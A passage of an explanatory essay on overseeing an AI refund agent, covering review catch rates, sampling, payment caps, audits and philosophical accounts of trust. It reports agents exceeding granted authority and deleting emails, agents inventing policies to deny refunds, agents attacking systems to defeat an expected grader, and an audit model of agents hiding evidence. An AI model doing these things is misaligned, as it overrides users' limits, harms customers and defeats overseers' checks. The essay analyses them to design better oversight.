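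One likely reason for the gap is that about 34% of the commands in the game were threats and the players knew it was a test, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The comparison is rough because the people and tasks also differed. But a refund reviewer whose agent errs on 2% of claims sees 49 right decisions for every wrong one, which is much closer to the testers' situation than to the game.

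Reviewers also need to avoid blocking too many safe actions. A refund reviewer who rejects every claim will stop all the false ones but will also refuse every honest customer. In the game, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five of the safe commands.

Other data suggest that people stop approving each step as they gain experience. In Anthropic's study of its coding agent, new users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. By about 750 sessions the figure was over 40%, but users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, as Blockchain News reported. Experienced users could be making a sensible move from approving every step to watching and stepping in.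 However, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the study's text as reposted by The Greek Courier, cautions that some users may just be changing a default setting they never liked. The figures also don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

### Checking every claim or checking a sample

A review team's value depends heavily on the share of errors it catches. If an agent decides 10,000 claims and gets 2% wrong, it makes 200 errors. All the figures in the table are illustrative except the 13.6%, which is taken from Anthropic's testers.

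| Arrangement | Claims checked | Errors stopped | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who catch 80% of errors | 10,000 | 160 | 40 |
| Reviewers who catch 30% | 10,000 | 60 | 140 |
| Reviewers who catch 13.6% | 10,000 | 27 | 173 |
| A random 5% sample, with reviewers who catch 80% | 500 | 8 | 192 |

The random sample gives almost no protection. It stops about eight errors, and only if staff check the claims before payment or can get the money back. But it also gives the retailer evidence of the agent's accuracy on live claims, for a twentieth of the work of a full review. Eight errors in 500 claims is a rate of 1.6%, and dividing by the 80% catch rate gives an estimated error rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9% to 3.9%.

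This works only if the retailer knows the catch rate, for example from planted claims. Reviewers who catch 30% of errors would find about three in the sample, and the company might report an error rate of 0.6% when the true rate is 2%. Having the same reviewers check all 10,000 claims would give the same wrong rate and make it look more precise. Having reviewers decide the sampled claims without seeing the agent's decision would help.

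To stop errors, staff should look where errors are likely. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that the best policy in their study was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people. People in the study made less effort when they saw a confident prediction. Also giving people the AI's predictions added a negligible benefit over simply dividing the cases this way.

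Suppose the 1,000 claims on which the refund agent is least confident contain 120 of its 200 errors. A random 1,000 would contain about 20, so clerks who decide the uncertain claims themselves could prevent about six times as many errors for the same effort. The retailer can't estimate the overall error rate from those claims, though, because it chose them for the agent's low confidence. It would still need a small random sample of all claims, including those on which the agent was confident. And if the agent is just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, sorting by confidence won't help clerks find errors.

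Whoever checks the agent's work must also be able to disagree with it. In *Beyond Automation*, Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) argue that meaningful oversight in medicine requires competence and independent judgement, and that a person's formal presence is not enough. A clerk who has to explain every disagreement with the agent to a manager may catch few of its errors.

### How a payment cap lowers the accuracy required

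Limits on harm allow a better argument for process controls than review does, because they change how accurate the agent needs to be. Relying on the agent pays when

error probability × loss per error < benefit per decision

If each automatic decision saves £4 in staff time and each error costs £400, the tolerable error rate is 4/400, or 1%. The calculation behind the 3/n bound requires 299 tests without an error to support a rate below 1% with 95% confidence, and the retailer has 300. If a payment cap reduces the loss from an error to £50, the tolerable rate rises to 4/50, or 8%, and 36 tests without an error are enough. These figures are illustrative too.

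A few lines of code have therefore saved the retailer 263 tests. The agent is no more accurate than before, but the company still has to demonstrate its accuracy, though to a lower standard, so someone who insists on demonstrated accuracy can accept this argument. The argument also doesn't depend on a disputed link between good development practice and good results. For a company with few test results, this is the most convincing way for a process control to justify reliance.

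Reviewers can also raise the tolerable error rate, but only if they catch enough errors. Suppose there is no cap and each review costs £2 a claim, which halves the saving. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, the average loss from an error falls from £400 to £80, and the tolerable rate rises from 1% to 2.5%. If they catch only 30%, the average loss is still £280, and the tolerable rate falls to about 0.7%. At these prices, if reviewers miss more than half the errors, the company needs a more accurate agent than it would with no reviewers.

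The argument for the cap depends on three assumptions. One is that the tests are representative. If a tenth of live claims concern phones, 36 randomly chosen tests would include about four, far too few to reveal that the agent gets 30% of phone claims wrong.

Another assumption is that errors are independent. Related errors weaken the test evidence and can also cause many losses at once. A fraudster who finds a photograph that fools the agent can reuse it under other names, and 1,000 such claims at £50 each would cost £50,000. A daily limit on total payments would contain that loss, but a limit per claim would not.

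The third assumption is that the cap holds, which depends largely on where the company puts it. An instruction in the agent's prompt is a weak barrier. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes research at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded the authority users had given them in 19.2% of test runs. It also reports that Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told an agent to suggest which emails to delete and wait for approval. The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, but it started deleting emails from her real one, apparently because the instruction had dropped out of its working memory. Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

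A limit in separate software doesn't depend on the agent's memory. *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (Neely, 2026) gives the example of ServiceNow's AI Passport, which keeps limits outside the model. ServiceNow demonstrated it with an agent that could process only refunds under $25. A vendor's demonstration is weak evidence that such a limit would withstand determined fraudsters, but the retailer can test its own cap by trying to bypass it.

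A cap on losses is much less useful if it sometimes fails. If the £50 limit failed for one error in five, the average loss per error would be £120 rather than £50. The tolerable error rate would then be 3.3%, and the retailer would need 89 clean tests instead of 36.

Even a cap that always holds does not prevent wrongful refusals. The Harvard Gazette (2026) reported on simulated businesses in which agents denied refunds by calling defects normal product variation or by inventing company policies. If the agent refuses a claim for a broken £300 phone, the customer loses £300, and the company may count this as a saving. The retailer should therefore include customers' losses in the calculation. It could also let the agent pay small refunds by itself but send every proposed refusal to a clerk, who would decide the claim from the original evidence.

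### Audits that an agent can anticipate

Checking a sample assumes that the records show what the agent did. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, use an economic model to work out what happens if an agent can alter them. The agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action, and if it takes the unauthorised one, it also chooses how much to hide. The company that provides the agent decides how often to audit and how large a penalty for detected violations to write into the agent's training objective. In simplified form, a violation is worthwhile for the agent when

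gain − cost of hiding > chance of an audit × chance that the evidence survives × penalty

A hypothetical example shows why more auditing can have mixed results. One agent would gain 5 from a violation, another would gain 10, and the penalty for being caught is 100. Hiding the evidence reduces the gain by 4 and lowers an audit's chance of finding it from 100% to 20%. If the company audits 4% of actions, both agents do best by violating the rules openly, and audits catch each of them 4% of the time. If the company audits 10%, the first agent does best by obeying, but the second does best by violating the rules and hiding the evidence, and audits catch that agent only 2% of the time.

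With equal numbers of the two agents, actual violations have fallen by half, but detected violations have fallen by three-quarters. A company that counted only the violations it found would overestimate how well its audits had worked. It could deter the second agent too by auditing more than 30% of actions, or by keeping audits at 10% and more than tripling the penalty. But if either agent could erase the evidence completely at a cost of 4, no audit rate or penalty would deter it.

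Gans and Holden show that rare random audits can deter every type of agent in their model if evidence of a violation survives attempts to hide it, the agent cannot learn beforehand whether it will be audited, and the penalty can exceed the loss of the task's reward. If an agent can easily erase the evidence, the company has to make hiding harder or violations less attractive, for example by giving the agent credit for stopping when there is no permitted way to finish.

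Gans and Holden apply this to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Many of the agents had already obtained the answers they needed by unauthorised means. They kept attacking other systems to defeat a check they expected on how they had obtained the answers, although OpenAI's grader made no such check. The evidence of the main violation survived. By Gans and Holden's analysis, the penalty failed because an agent could lose no more than its credit for the task, and the timing failed because OpenAI had fixed the grader in advance and agents could gain by learning about it.

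Nordqvist (2026) stresses in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* that the model is a theoretical prediction, not a measured failure rate. The model also concerns agents that respond to incentives. A refund agent that misreads a photograph isn't concealing anything, so auditing it more often will simply reveal more of its errors. The retailer can't choose the penalty because it doesn't set the training objective, but it could ask the supplier whether training rewarded the agent for passing doubtful claims to a clerk or only for closing claims.

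The retailer does control its own records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises organisations that deploy agents to protect their logs and make any tampering evident. For refunds, reviewers could start from the bank's list of payments and the customers' original messages, which the agent cannot edit, and check the agent's explanation against them.

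## Whether an AI system can be trusted or only relied on

A retailer that checks its agent's explanations against the bank's records relies on the agent, but it would be odd to say the retailer trusts it. Many philosophers think the retailer couldn't trust the agent even if it stopped checking, because trust makes sense only towards people and perhaps organisations. Others think people can trust an AI system, just as they trust ropes, phones and the ground they walk on. If process controls can justify only reliance, an audit can't justify "trust in AI" unless the trust is in somebody behind the system.

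### Disappointment and betrayal

Most of the debate starts from Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which distinguishes trust from reliance. For Baier, trust is reliance on another person's goodwill. Someone who trusts accepts that the other person could harm them, but doesn't expect it. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, supposedly used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them, because they relied on his habits without trusting him.

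Another of Baier's examples closely resembles a process control. After someone poisons food on a shop's shelves, customers no longer trust the other shoppers. They may still have to buy food there, and they can rely on new security guards to frighten poisoners off. Similarly, a payment cap may make it safe to let the refund agent act, but it gives nobody a reason to think the agent means well.

Baier also analyses trust as having three parts, in which one person trusts another with something they value. The trusted person usually has limited discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if they meant well. A clerk who rewrote the returns policy because customers found it confusing would make the same mistake, even if every refund was correct.

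Expecting goodwill may not be what separates trust from reliance, though. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, C. Thi Nguyen (2022) cites Onora O'Neill's observation that a patient may trust a doctor simply for being professional, without expecting any goodwill. Conversely, in Richard Holton's example, a confidence trickster can rely on a victim's good nature without trusting the victim.

Katherine Hawley bases trust on commitment rather than goodwill. As Nguyen describes her account, to trust someone is to believe they have made a commitment and to rely on them to meet it. Kant had made no commitment to keep regular hours, so the neighbours had no grounds for complaint. Lewendon-Evans, in a review of Hawley's *How To Be Trustworthy*, notes that she also uses commitment to explain distrust and betrayal. This helps to distinguish distrust from a lack of trust. Most people neither trust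 nor distrust their doctor to repair their car, because car repairs are not part of a doctor's job.

Hawley's account suits business better than Baier's. If the retailer's website promises a refund for any item that arrives damaged, a customer who receives one can hold the company to that promise, whether or not anyone there feels goodwill towards customers.

### The case against trusting AI

Mark Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, compares three accounts of trust. On the rational account, to trust someone is to predict that they will do what is needed, whatever their reasons. The affective account adds an expectation of goodwill, and the normative account adds an expectation that they will do what they ought to do. All three accounts involve confidence in someone, a belief that they are competent, and vulnerability to what they do. Ryan accepts that people can have this confidence and belief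 about an AI system and be vulnerable to what it does.

The other two accounts also require a suitable motive and the possibility of betrayal, and Ryan thinks AI can't meet these requirements. An AI system can't care that someone is counting on it, which rules out affective trust, and it can't bear moral responsibility, which rules out normative trust. Ryan argues that the remaining account, the rational one, describes reliance rather than trust. In an example from Nancy Potter, a sexist employer treats female staff well only for fear of legal sanctions. The staff can predict this behaviour and rely on it, but they would hardly call the employer trustworthy.

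Some audited companies may be in the employer's position. If a supplier keeps good records and fixes faults only because its certificate depends on them, the retailer can rely on the supplier as long as the audits continue. To trust the supplier, the retailer would need a reason to expect the same conduct when nobody is checking.

Ryan was responding to an expert group of the European Commission, whose 2019 guidelines called for trust in AI technology itself as well as in the people and organisations behind it. Thomas Metzinger, a member of that group, dismissed the idea of trustworthy AI as "conceptual nonsense". Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, point out that this objection implies that neither "trustworthy" nor "untrustworthy" applies to AI, just as it makes no sense to ask what colour a number is.

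If that is right, better evidence can't justify trusting an AI system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trust can be unwarranted either because it is badly supported or because the conditions for it don't exist. An agent that had made a million correct refunds would still have no goodwill or moral responsibility, so the retailer would have excellent grounds for relying on it but none for trusting it.

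Ryan also worries that if people think an AI broke their trust, the company that built it may find it easier to deny responsibility. For example, a carmaker might blame a crash on the car's own decision.

Pepijn Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what trust is for. Trust lets people know that others depend on them. In a summary for general readers, *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Al explains that a trustworthy person treats being counted on as an extra reason to do what is needed, so trusting someone can make them more likely to do it. Trusting a car doesn't make it less likely to break down, and trusting YouTube doesn't make it recommend better videos.

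Organisations differ from cars because the people in them can respond to being trusted. Al holds that a hospital whose staff are indifferent to patients' trust is not trustworthy, although its care may be perfect. That seems too demanding for most purposes, because a patient would do better to choose an indifferent hospital with perfect care than a responsive one that makes mistakes.

Al's argument covers only narrow AI, meaning systems built for limited tasks, and language models complicate it. A refund agent may well give a different answer to a customer who writes "I'm counting on you" than to one who sends only an order number. But a fraudster can type the same words, so the agent may be responding only to a claim of dependence, whereas a trustworthy person responds to the fact that someone depends on them. Kind clerks also fall for false pleas, so this difference doesn't separate people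 from machines as clearly as the YouTube example does. The retailer should test how sensitive the agent is to such pleas, and that sensitivity is hardly a reason to trust it.

### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Nguyen makes the best case that people can trust objects. To trust something, in Nguyen's sense, is to rely on it without stopping to ask whether it will work. A novice climber who nervously tests a rope before putting weight on it and an experienced climber who doesn't think about the rope both rely on it, but only the experienced climber trusts it. People who trust something in this way accept at once that it will do its job and tend to brush aside doubts, although strong enough evidence can still change their minds.

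The attitude can disappear while reliance stays the same. After another driver hit Nguyen's car head-on, Nguyen still relied on other drivers and thought no worse of their intentions, but could no longer stop worrying about them. Nguyen describes this change as a loss of trust.

Betrayal by an object is harder to explain. Nguyen argues that people use unquestioning trust to make outside things part of how they think and act. Someone who trusts a phone calendar treats it almost like their own memory. If it fails, they feel something sharper than disappointment, because something they treated as part of themselves has stopped working. That is why people speak of betrayal by a failing memory, or by the ground in an earthquake, although neither made a commitment. Nguyen would only be annoyed if a bookshelf collapsed, because people don't make bookshelves part of how they think and act.

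To the objection that this is a metaphor, Nguyen replies that people must still have a reason for using that particular metaphor, and he proposes unquestioning trust as a second kind of trust alongside trust in people. *Hinge trust* (Coliva, 2025) likewise describes a basic form of trust that people can have in objects and artefacts as well as in one another.

On this account, the retailer's staff trust the refund agent once they stop questioning its individual decisions, even if the company still measures its overall performance. Nguyen gives the example of a scientist who studies the failings of human memory but still acts on her own memories without questioning them. Similarly, the finance director could let each payment go through unquestioned and still read a weekly report on a random sample of claims. Reviewing every claim before payment would be incompatible with this kind of trust.

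The fact that staff have stopped asking questions does not show that they should have. Nguyen's trust seems much like the state of mind in which people miss whatever the automation failed to flag. In the New Statesman (2021), Nguyen wrote that such trust opens pipelines into the mind that are both efficient and dangerous. According to the introduction to a Prindle Institute interview with Nguyen, it also puts people at the mercy of large corporations.

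How climbers learn to trust their ropes suggests when it is reasonable to stop asking whether something is reliable. Nguyen describes a training method in which climbers jump off the wall again and again until falling bores them. Their boredom is justified because every practice fall tests what they need the rope to do. A clerk may grow just as bored after watching the agent decide 2,000 easy bedding claims correctly, but those claims hardly test whether it can recognise a faked photograph of a phone.

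### Choosing a concept

Baier's account implies that Kant's neighbours merely relied on him, while Nguyen's implies that they trusted him if they had stopped checking. Juri Viehoff's *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023) argues that this disagreement is real and that examining examples more closely won't settle it, because the answer is partly a choice. Viehoff treats it as a problem in conceptual engineering, asking which version of a concept would serve people best. A good concept of trust should distinguish trust from reliance, help to explain what people do, fit how they feel when things go wrong, and make sense of distrust.

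Viehoff thinks either concept would do if everyone shared one definition and used it knowingly. In practice people use the word "trust" loosely, which makes the arguments for reserving it for people and organisations less decisive than they look. One drawback of the narrow concept is that it also rules out distrust. Under it, a clerk can neither trust nor distrust the agent with phone claims, yet "I don't trust it with phones" may be very useful for a manager to hear.

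A defender of the narrow concept could say that the clerk should call the agent unreliable. That works for ordinary errors, but less well if the supplier has set the agent up to refuse doubtful claims in order to save money, since the agent might do that very reliably. "Distrust" seems the better word here, though the clerk would mostly be distrusting the supplier.

Viehoff describes a middle position proposed by Philip Nickel. In his view, people trust an AI system when they give it discretion over something that matters and expect it to serve its purpose. They expect the system to perform, but they blame its designers if it doesn't. This fits the refund case well, because the retailer gives the agent discretion over payments up to £50 and complains to the supplier if the agent misuses it. Zanotti and colleagues also want to keep the idea of trustworthy AI, as something related to trust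 between people but distinct from it, and to apply it to the ethical choices made in designing and using a system.

None of these proposals has won general agreement. In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Andrea Ferrario (2025) reviewed the debate and saw no end to it. Experiments had not helped much either, because they had not produced consistent, methodologically sound evidence on how people come to trust AI.

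Ferrario argues for treating reliance as the basic idea and trust as a measure of its efficiency. Reliance should be appropriate, efficient, and grounded in what the system can do. When reliance is appropriate, someone trusts a system more if they spend less on monitoring it or are more confident that it is reliable. If a check costs £2, a retailer that checks every claim spends £2 per claim, and one that checks a random 5% spends an average of 10p. If the agent is accurate enough for both policies to be appropriate, the second retailer trusts it more.

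This account of trust gives a company something to measure and stops anyone from presenting trust as a substitute for accuracy. It also leaves out betrayal, which many philosophers wanted the word "trust" to cover. Ferrario expects that some of them will never accept the account.

### Evidence from inside and outside the system

Anyone who thinks AI can be trusted still has to say what would justify that trust. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* adapts a distinction from Alon Jacovi and colleagues between intrinsic and extrinsic sources of trust. An intrinsic source is the way a system works, as when people can follow its reasoning and find that it matches good human reasoning. An extrinsic source is evidence from outside the system, mainly of how it behaves in a particular setting. Rigorous evaluation and proper regulation strengthen extrinsic trust.

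If the refund agent can be shown to compare the photograph with the order record, as a good clerk would, that is an intrinsic reason to trust it. The 300 clean tests are an extrinsic reason. Process controls mostly provide extrinsic reasons, and only indirectly. A rule that someone must re-run the tests after every update makes the test evidence more dependable, but nobody learns how often the agent is right until someone follows the rule and reports the results.

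According to the article, people should also have good reasons for trusting a good system. A patient might trust an excellent doctor only because the doctor is a distant friend of the patient's sister-in-law. The treatment may go well, but trusting doctors for such reasons would just as easily lead the patient to a bad one. Similarly, a finance director who approves an accurate agent because its certificate looks impressive is lucky that the agent is accurate.

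Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe a real case of misplaced trust. Zholia Alemi practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Patients very likely trusted Alemi as a competent professional because they did not know this.

### What process controls can justify

Durán and Pozzi divide trust into reliance and an "extra factor", such as responsibility, commitment or goodwill. Patients rely on a doctor's training and also expect the doctor to act in their interests. The reliability indicators of computational reliabilism are relevant to reliance.

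Most of the retailer's controls concern that part too, but a few concern the extra factor. If a named manager answers for wrong decisions and customers can appeal, somebody has taken on a duty to correct errors. That duty isn't evidence of how often the agent makes them, but it does give customers someone they could sensibly trust.

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, who all worked at Google at the time, ask in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (2024) when trust in assistants and their developers is justified. Both need to be competent and aligned with the user's values and interests. An assistant that books holidays well but favours airlines that have paid for access to its user is competent but badly aligned. Users cannot easily judge either quality, so Manzini and colleagues call for evidence at three levels.

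Manzini and colleagues think measures are needed in the assistant's design, in organisational practices and in third-party governance, partly because companies have commercial interests that compete with those of users. Developers should evaluate the assistant throughout development, study how people interact with it, and avoid features that invite more trust than it deserves. They should also set up internal review bodies, independent testing teams and monitoring after release, and publish how they manage risks. Auditors, regulators and standards bodies should check that companies' own monitoring is sound and give users a way to seek redress.

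The refund agent works for the retailer, but its decisions affect the customer, a problem that a personal assistant mostly doesn't raise. An agent that refused every borderline claim might be well aligned with the retailer's short-term interests but badly aligned with the customer's. Evidence could therefore satisfy the finance director at all three levels and still give the customer little reason to trust anyone.

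Manzini and colleagues also draw on philosophers who hold that the more evidence people have, the less they need to trust. A patient who knows nothing about the motives of a hospital's staff can still have confidence in the hospital because of professional rules, certification and the law. On this view, people whose interests may conflict should depend on such assurances rather than on trust. Process controls would then reduce the need for trust, like the guards in Baier's shop. Some need for trust would remain, because Manzini and colleagues regard documentation of good practice as a signal of trustworthiness, not proof of it.

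In *AI and Trust*, the security expert Bruce Schneier distinguishes interpersonal trust, which concerns a person's intentions, from social trust, which lets strangers deal with one another because laws and security technology make their behaviour predictable. Asking a friend to deliver a package across town takes interpersonal trust, while using the post office takes social trust. Uber passengers and drivers can get into a car together because the company tracks and rates them both.

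Schneier's social trust is very close to what philosophers call reliance. Schneier thinks companies deserve only this kind of trust, because they behave only as well as the law and their reputations make them. People who think of a company as a friend make a mistake the company can exploit, and a chatty AI system makes that mistake easier. Schneier therefore wants laws binding the companies that control AI, with penalties large enough to change their conduct.

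Philosophers disagree about whether organisations can be trusted or only relied on. Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, counts firms and government bodies among the things people can trust. Durán and Pozzi see no great difficulty in calling the World Health Organization trustworthy because it puts global public health first. Hawley doubted that trust in groups amounts to more than reliance. One reply is that groups, like people, can make commitments and act on them.

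A company's conduct can provide some evidence either way. Suppose the retailer discovers that its agent wrongly refused 400 claims last year, and repays all 400 customers although none had complained. Fear of a regulator might explain the repayments, but a company that took its commitments seriously would also make them. An audit that recorded such episodes would be relevant to trust as well as reliance.

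### Borrowed trust

Ryan and Al both recommend relying on the system and trusting the people and organisations accountable for it. In Ryan's example, eBay's users rely on its algorithms to show them relevant products, but trust the company to protect them from scams. This directs blame at those who can respond to it, since blaming an algorithm won't change it.

It might also let a company use its reputation to get people to rely on a product that hasn't been shown to be reliable. Customers who have always found a retailer honest might assume that its new refund agent is accurate. Nguyen's example of climbers shows why that doesn't follow. A climber may think highly of a rope's manufacturer and still need to know whether this rope will hold after years of wear. An AI agent can change faster than a rope, and models from a single developer have cheated at very different rates in tests.

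Companies also have reasons to encourage the mistake. Manzini and colleagues cite an observation that public commitments can improve a company's reputation immediately, while breaking them often has few repercussions. They mention the tobacco industry and Volkswagen's emissions scandal as cases where companies appear to have betrayed customers' trust.

The objection shows that a company's honesty doesn't establish that its agent works, since an honest company can be wrong about its own product. Customers can still place a narrower kind of trust in the retailer. They can trust it to tell the truth about the agent's results, switch the agent off if it fails, and correct wrong decisions, because the company controls those things and can make commitments about them.

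This narrower kind of trust can even support reliance on the agent, by a calculable amount. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 2% of claims and each wrong refusal costs a customer £60, an average loss of £1.20 a claim. If every one of those customers appealed and staff corrected 90% of the refusals, the loss would fall to 12p. If only a third appealed, it would be 84p. Like the payment cap, the company's promise reduces the average loss per error but not the number of errors, and the size of the reduction depends on how many customers appeal.

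Some promises are also evidence about the product. Suppose the supplier promises to repay the retailer for every wrong payment. If the agent handles 5,000 claims a month and the average wrong payment is £50, the promise would cost the supplier £2,500 a month at an error rate of 1% and £25,000 at 10%. A supplier with a bad agent has much more reason to avoid such a promise, so making one is some evidence of accuracy, provided the supplier knows its agent's error rate and the small print doesn't limit what it pays. An ethics charter is weaker evidence because it costs the supplier about the same whether the agent is good or bad.

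Encouraging trust also creates a moral obligation. Baier (1994), in *The possibility of sustaining trust*, calls it uncontroversial that betraying trust one has encouraged is a grave wrong. A supplier that advertises a "trustworthy" agent therefore takes on a greater obligation than one that publishes an error rate and leaves customers to decide. If the advertised agent fails because the supplier never tested it properly, customers can complain of a betrayal as well as a faulty product.

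### The accounts applied to one wrong refusal

Suppose the refund agent refuses a genuine claim for a broken £300 phone. The accounts disagree about who or what people were trusting and how to respond.

| Account | Who or what is the object of trust | Evidence that counts | Fitting response to the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baier | People at the retailer | Signs that they want to treat customers fairly, even at some cost to profit | A sense of betrayal if they didn't care, and disappointment if they made an honest mistake |
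| Hawley | The retailer, if people can trust groups | What it promised, and whether it has kept such promises | Holding it to the promise |
| Ryan | The companies and their staff, with only reliance on the agent | Test results for the agent, and past conduct for the companies | Disappointment with the agent and blame for the companies |
| Al | People and institutions that can respond to trust | What they change when they learn that customers depend on them | Blame, because it may alter what they do next |
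| Nguyen | The agent, once staff stop questioning its decisions | A good record on claims as difficult as this one | A feeling of betrayal, and a return to checking |
| Ferrario | The agent, to a measurable degree | Its accuracy and the cost of monitoring it | More monitoring of phone claims |
| Schneier | The laws and systems that constrain the companies | Rules that someone enforces | Penalties large enough to change the companies' conduct |
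| Manzini and colleagues | The agent and its developer | Competence and alignment, at all three levels | Redress from the company or through an outside body |
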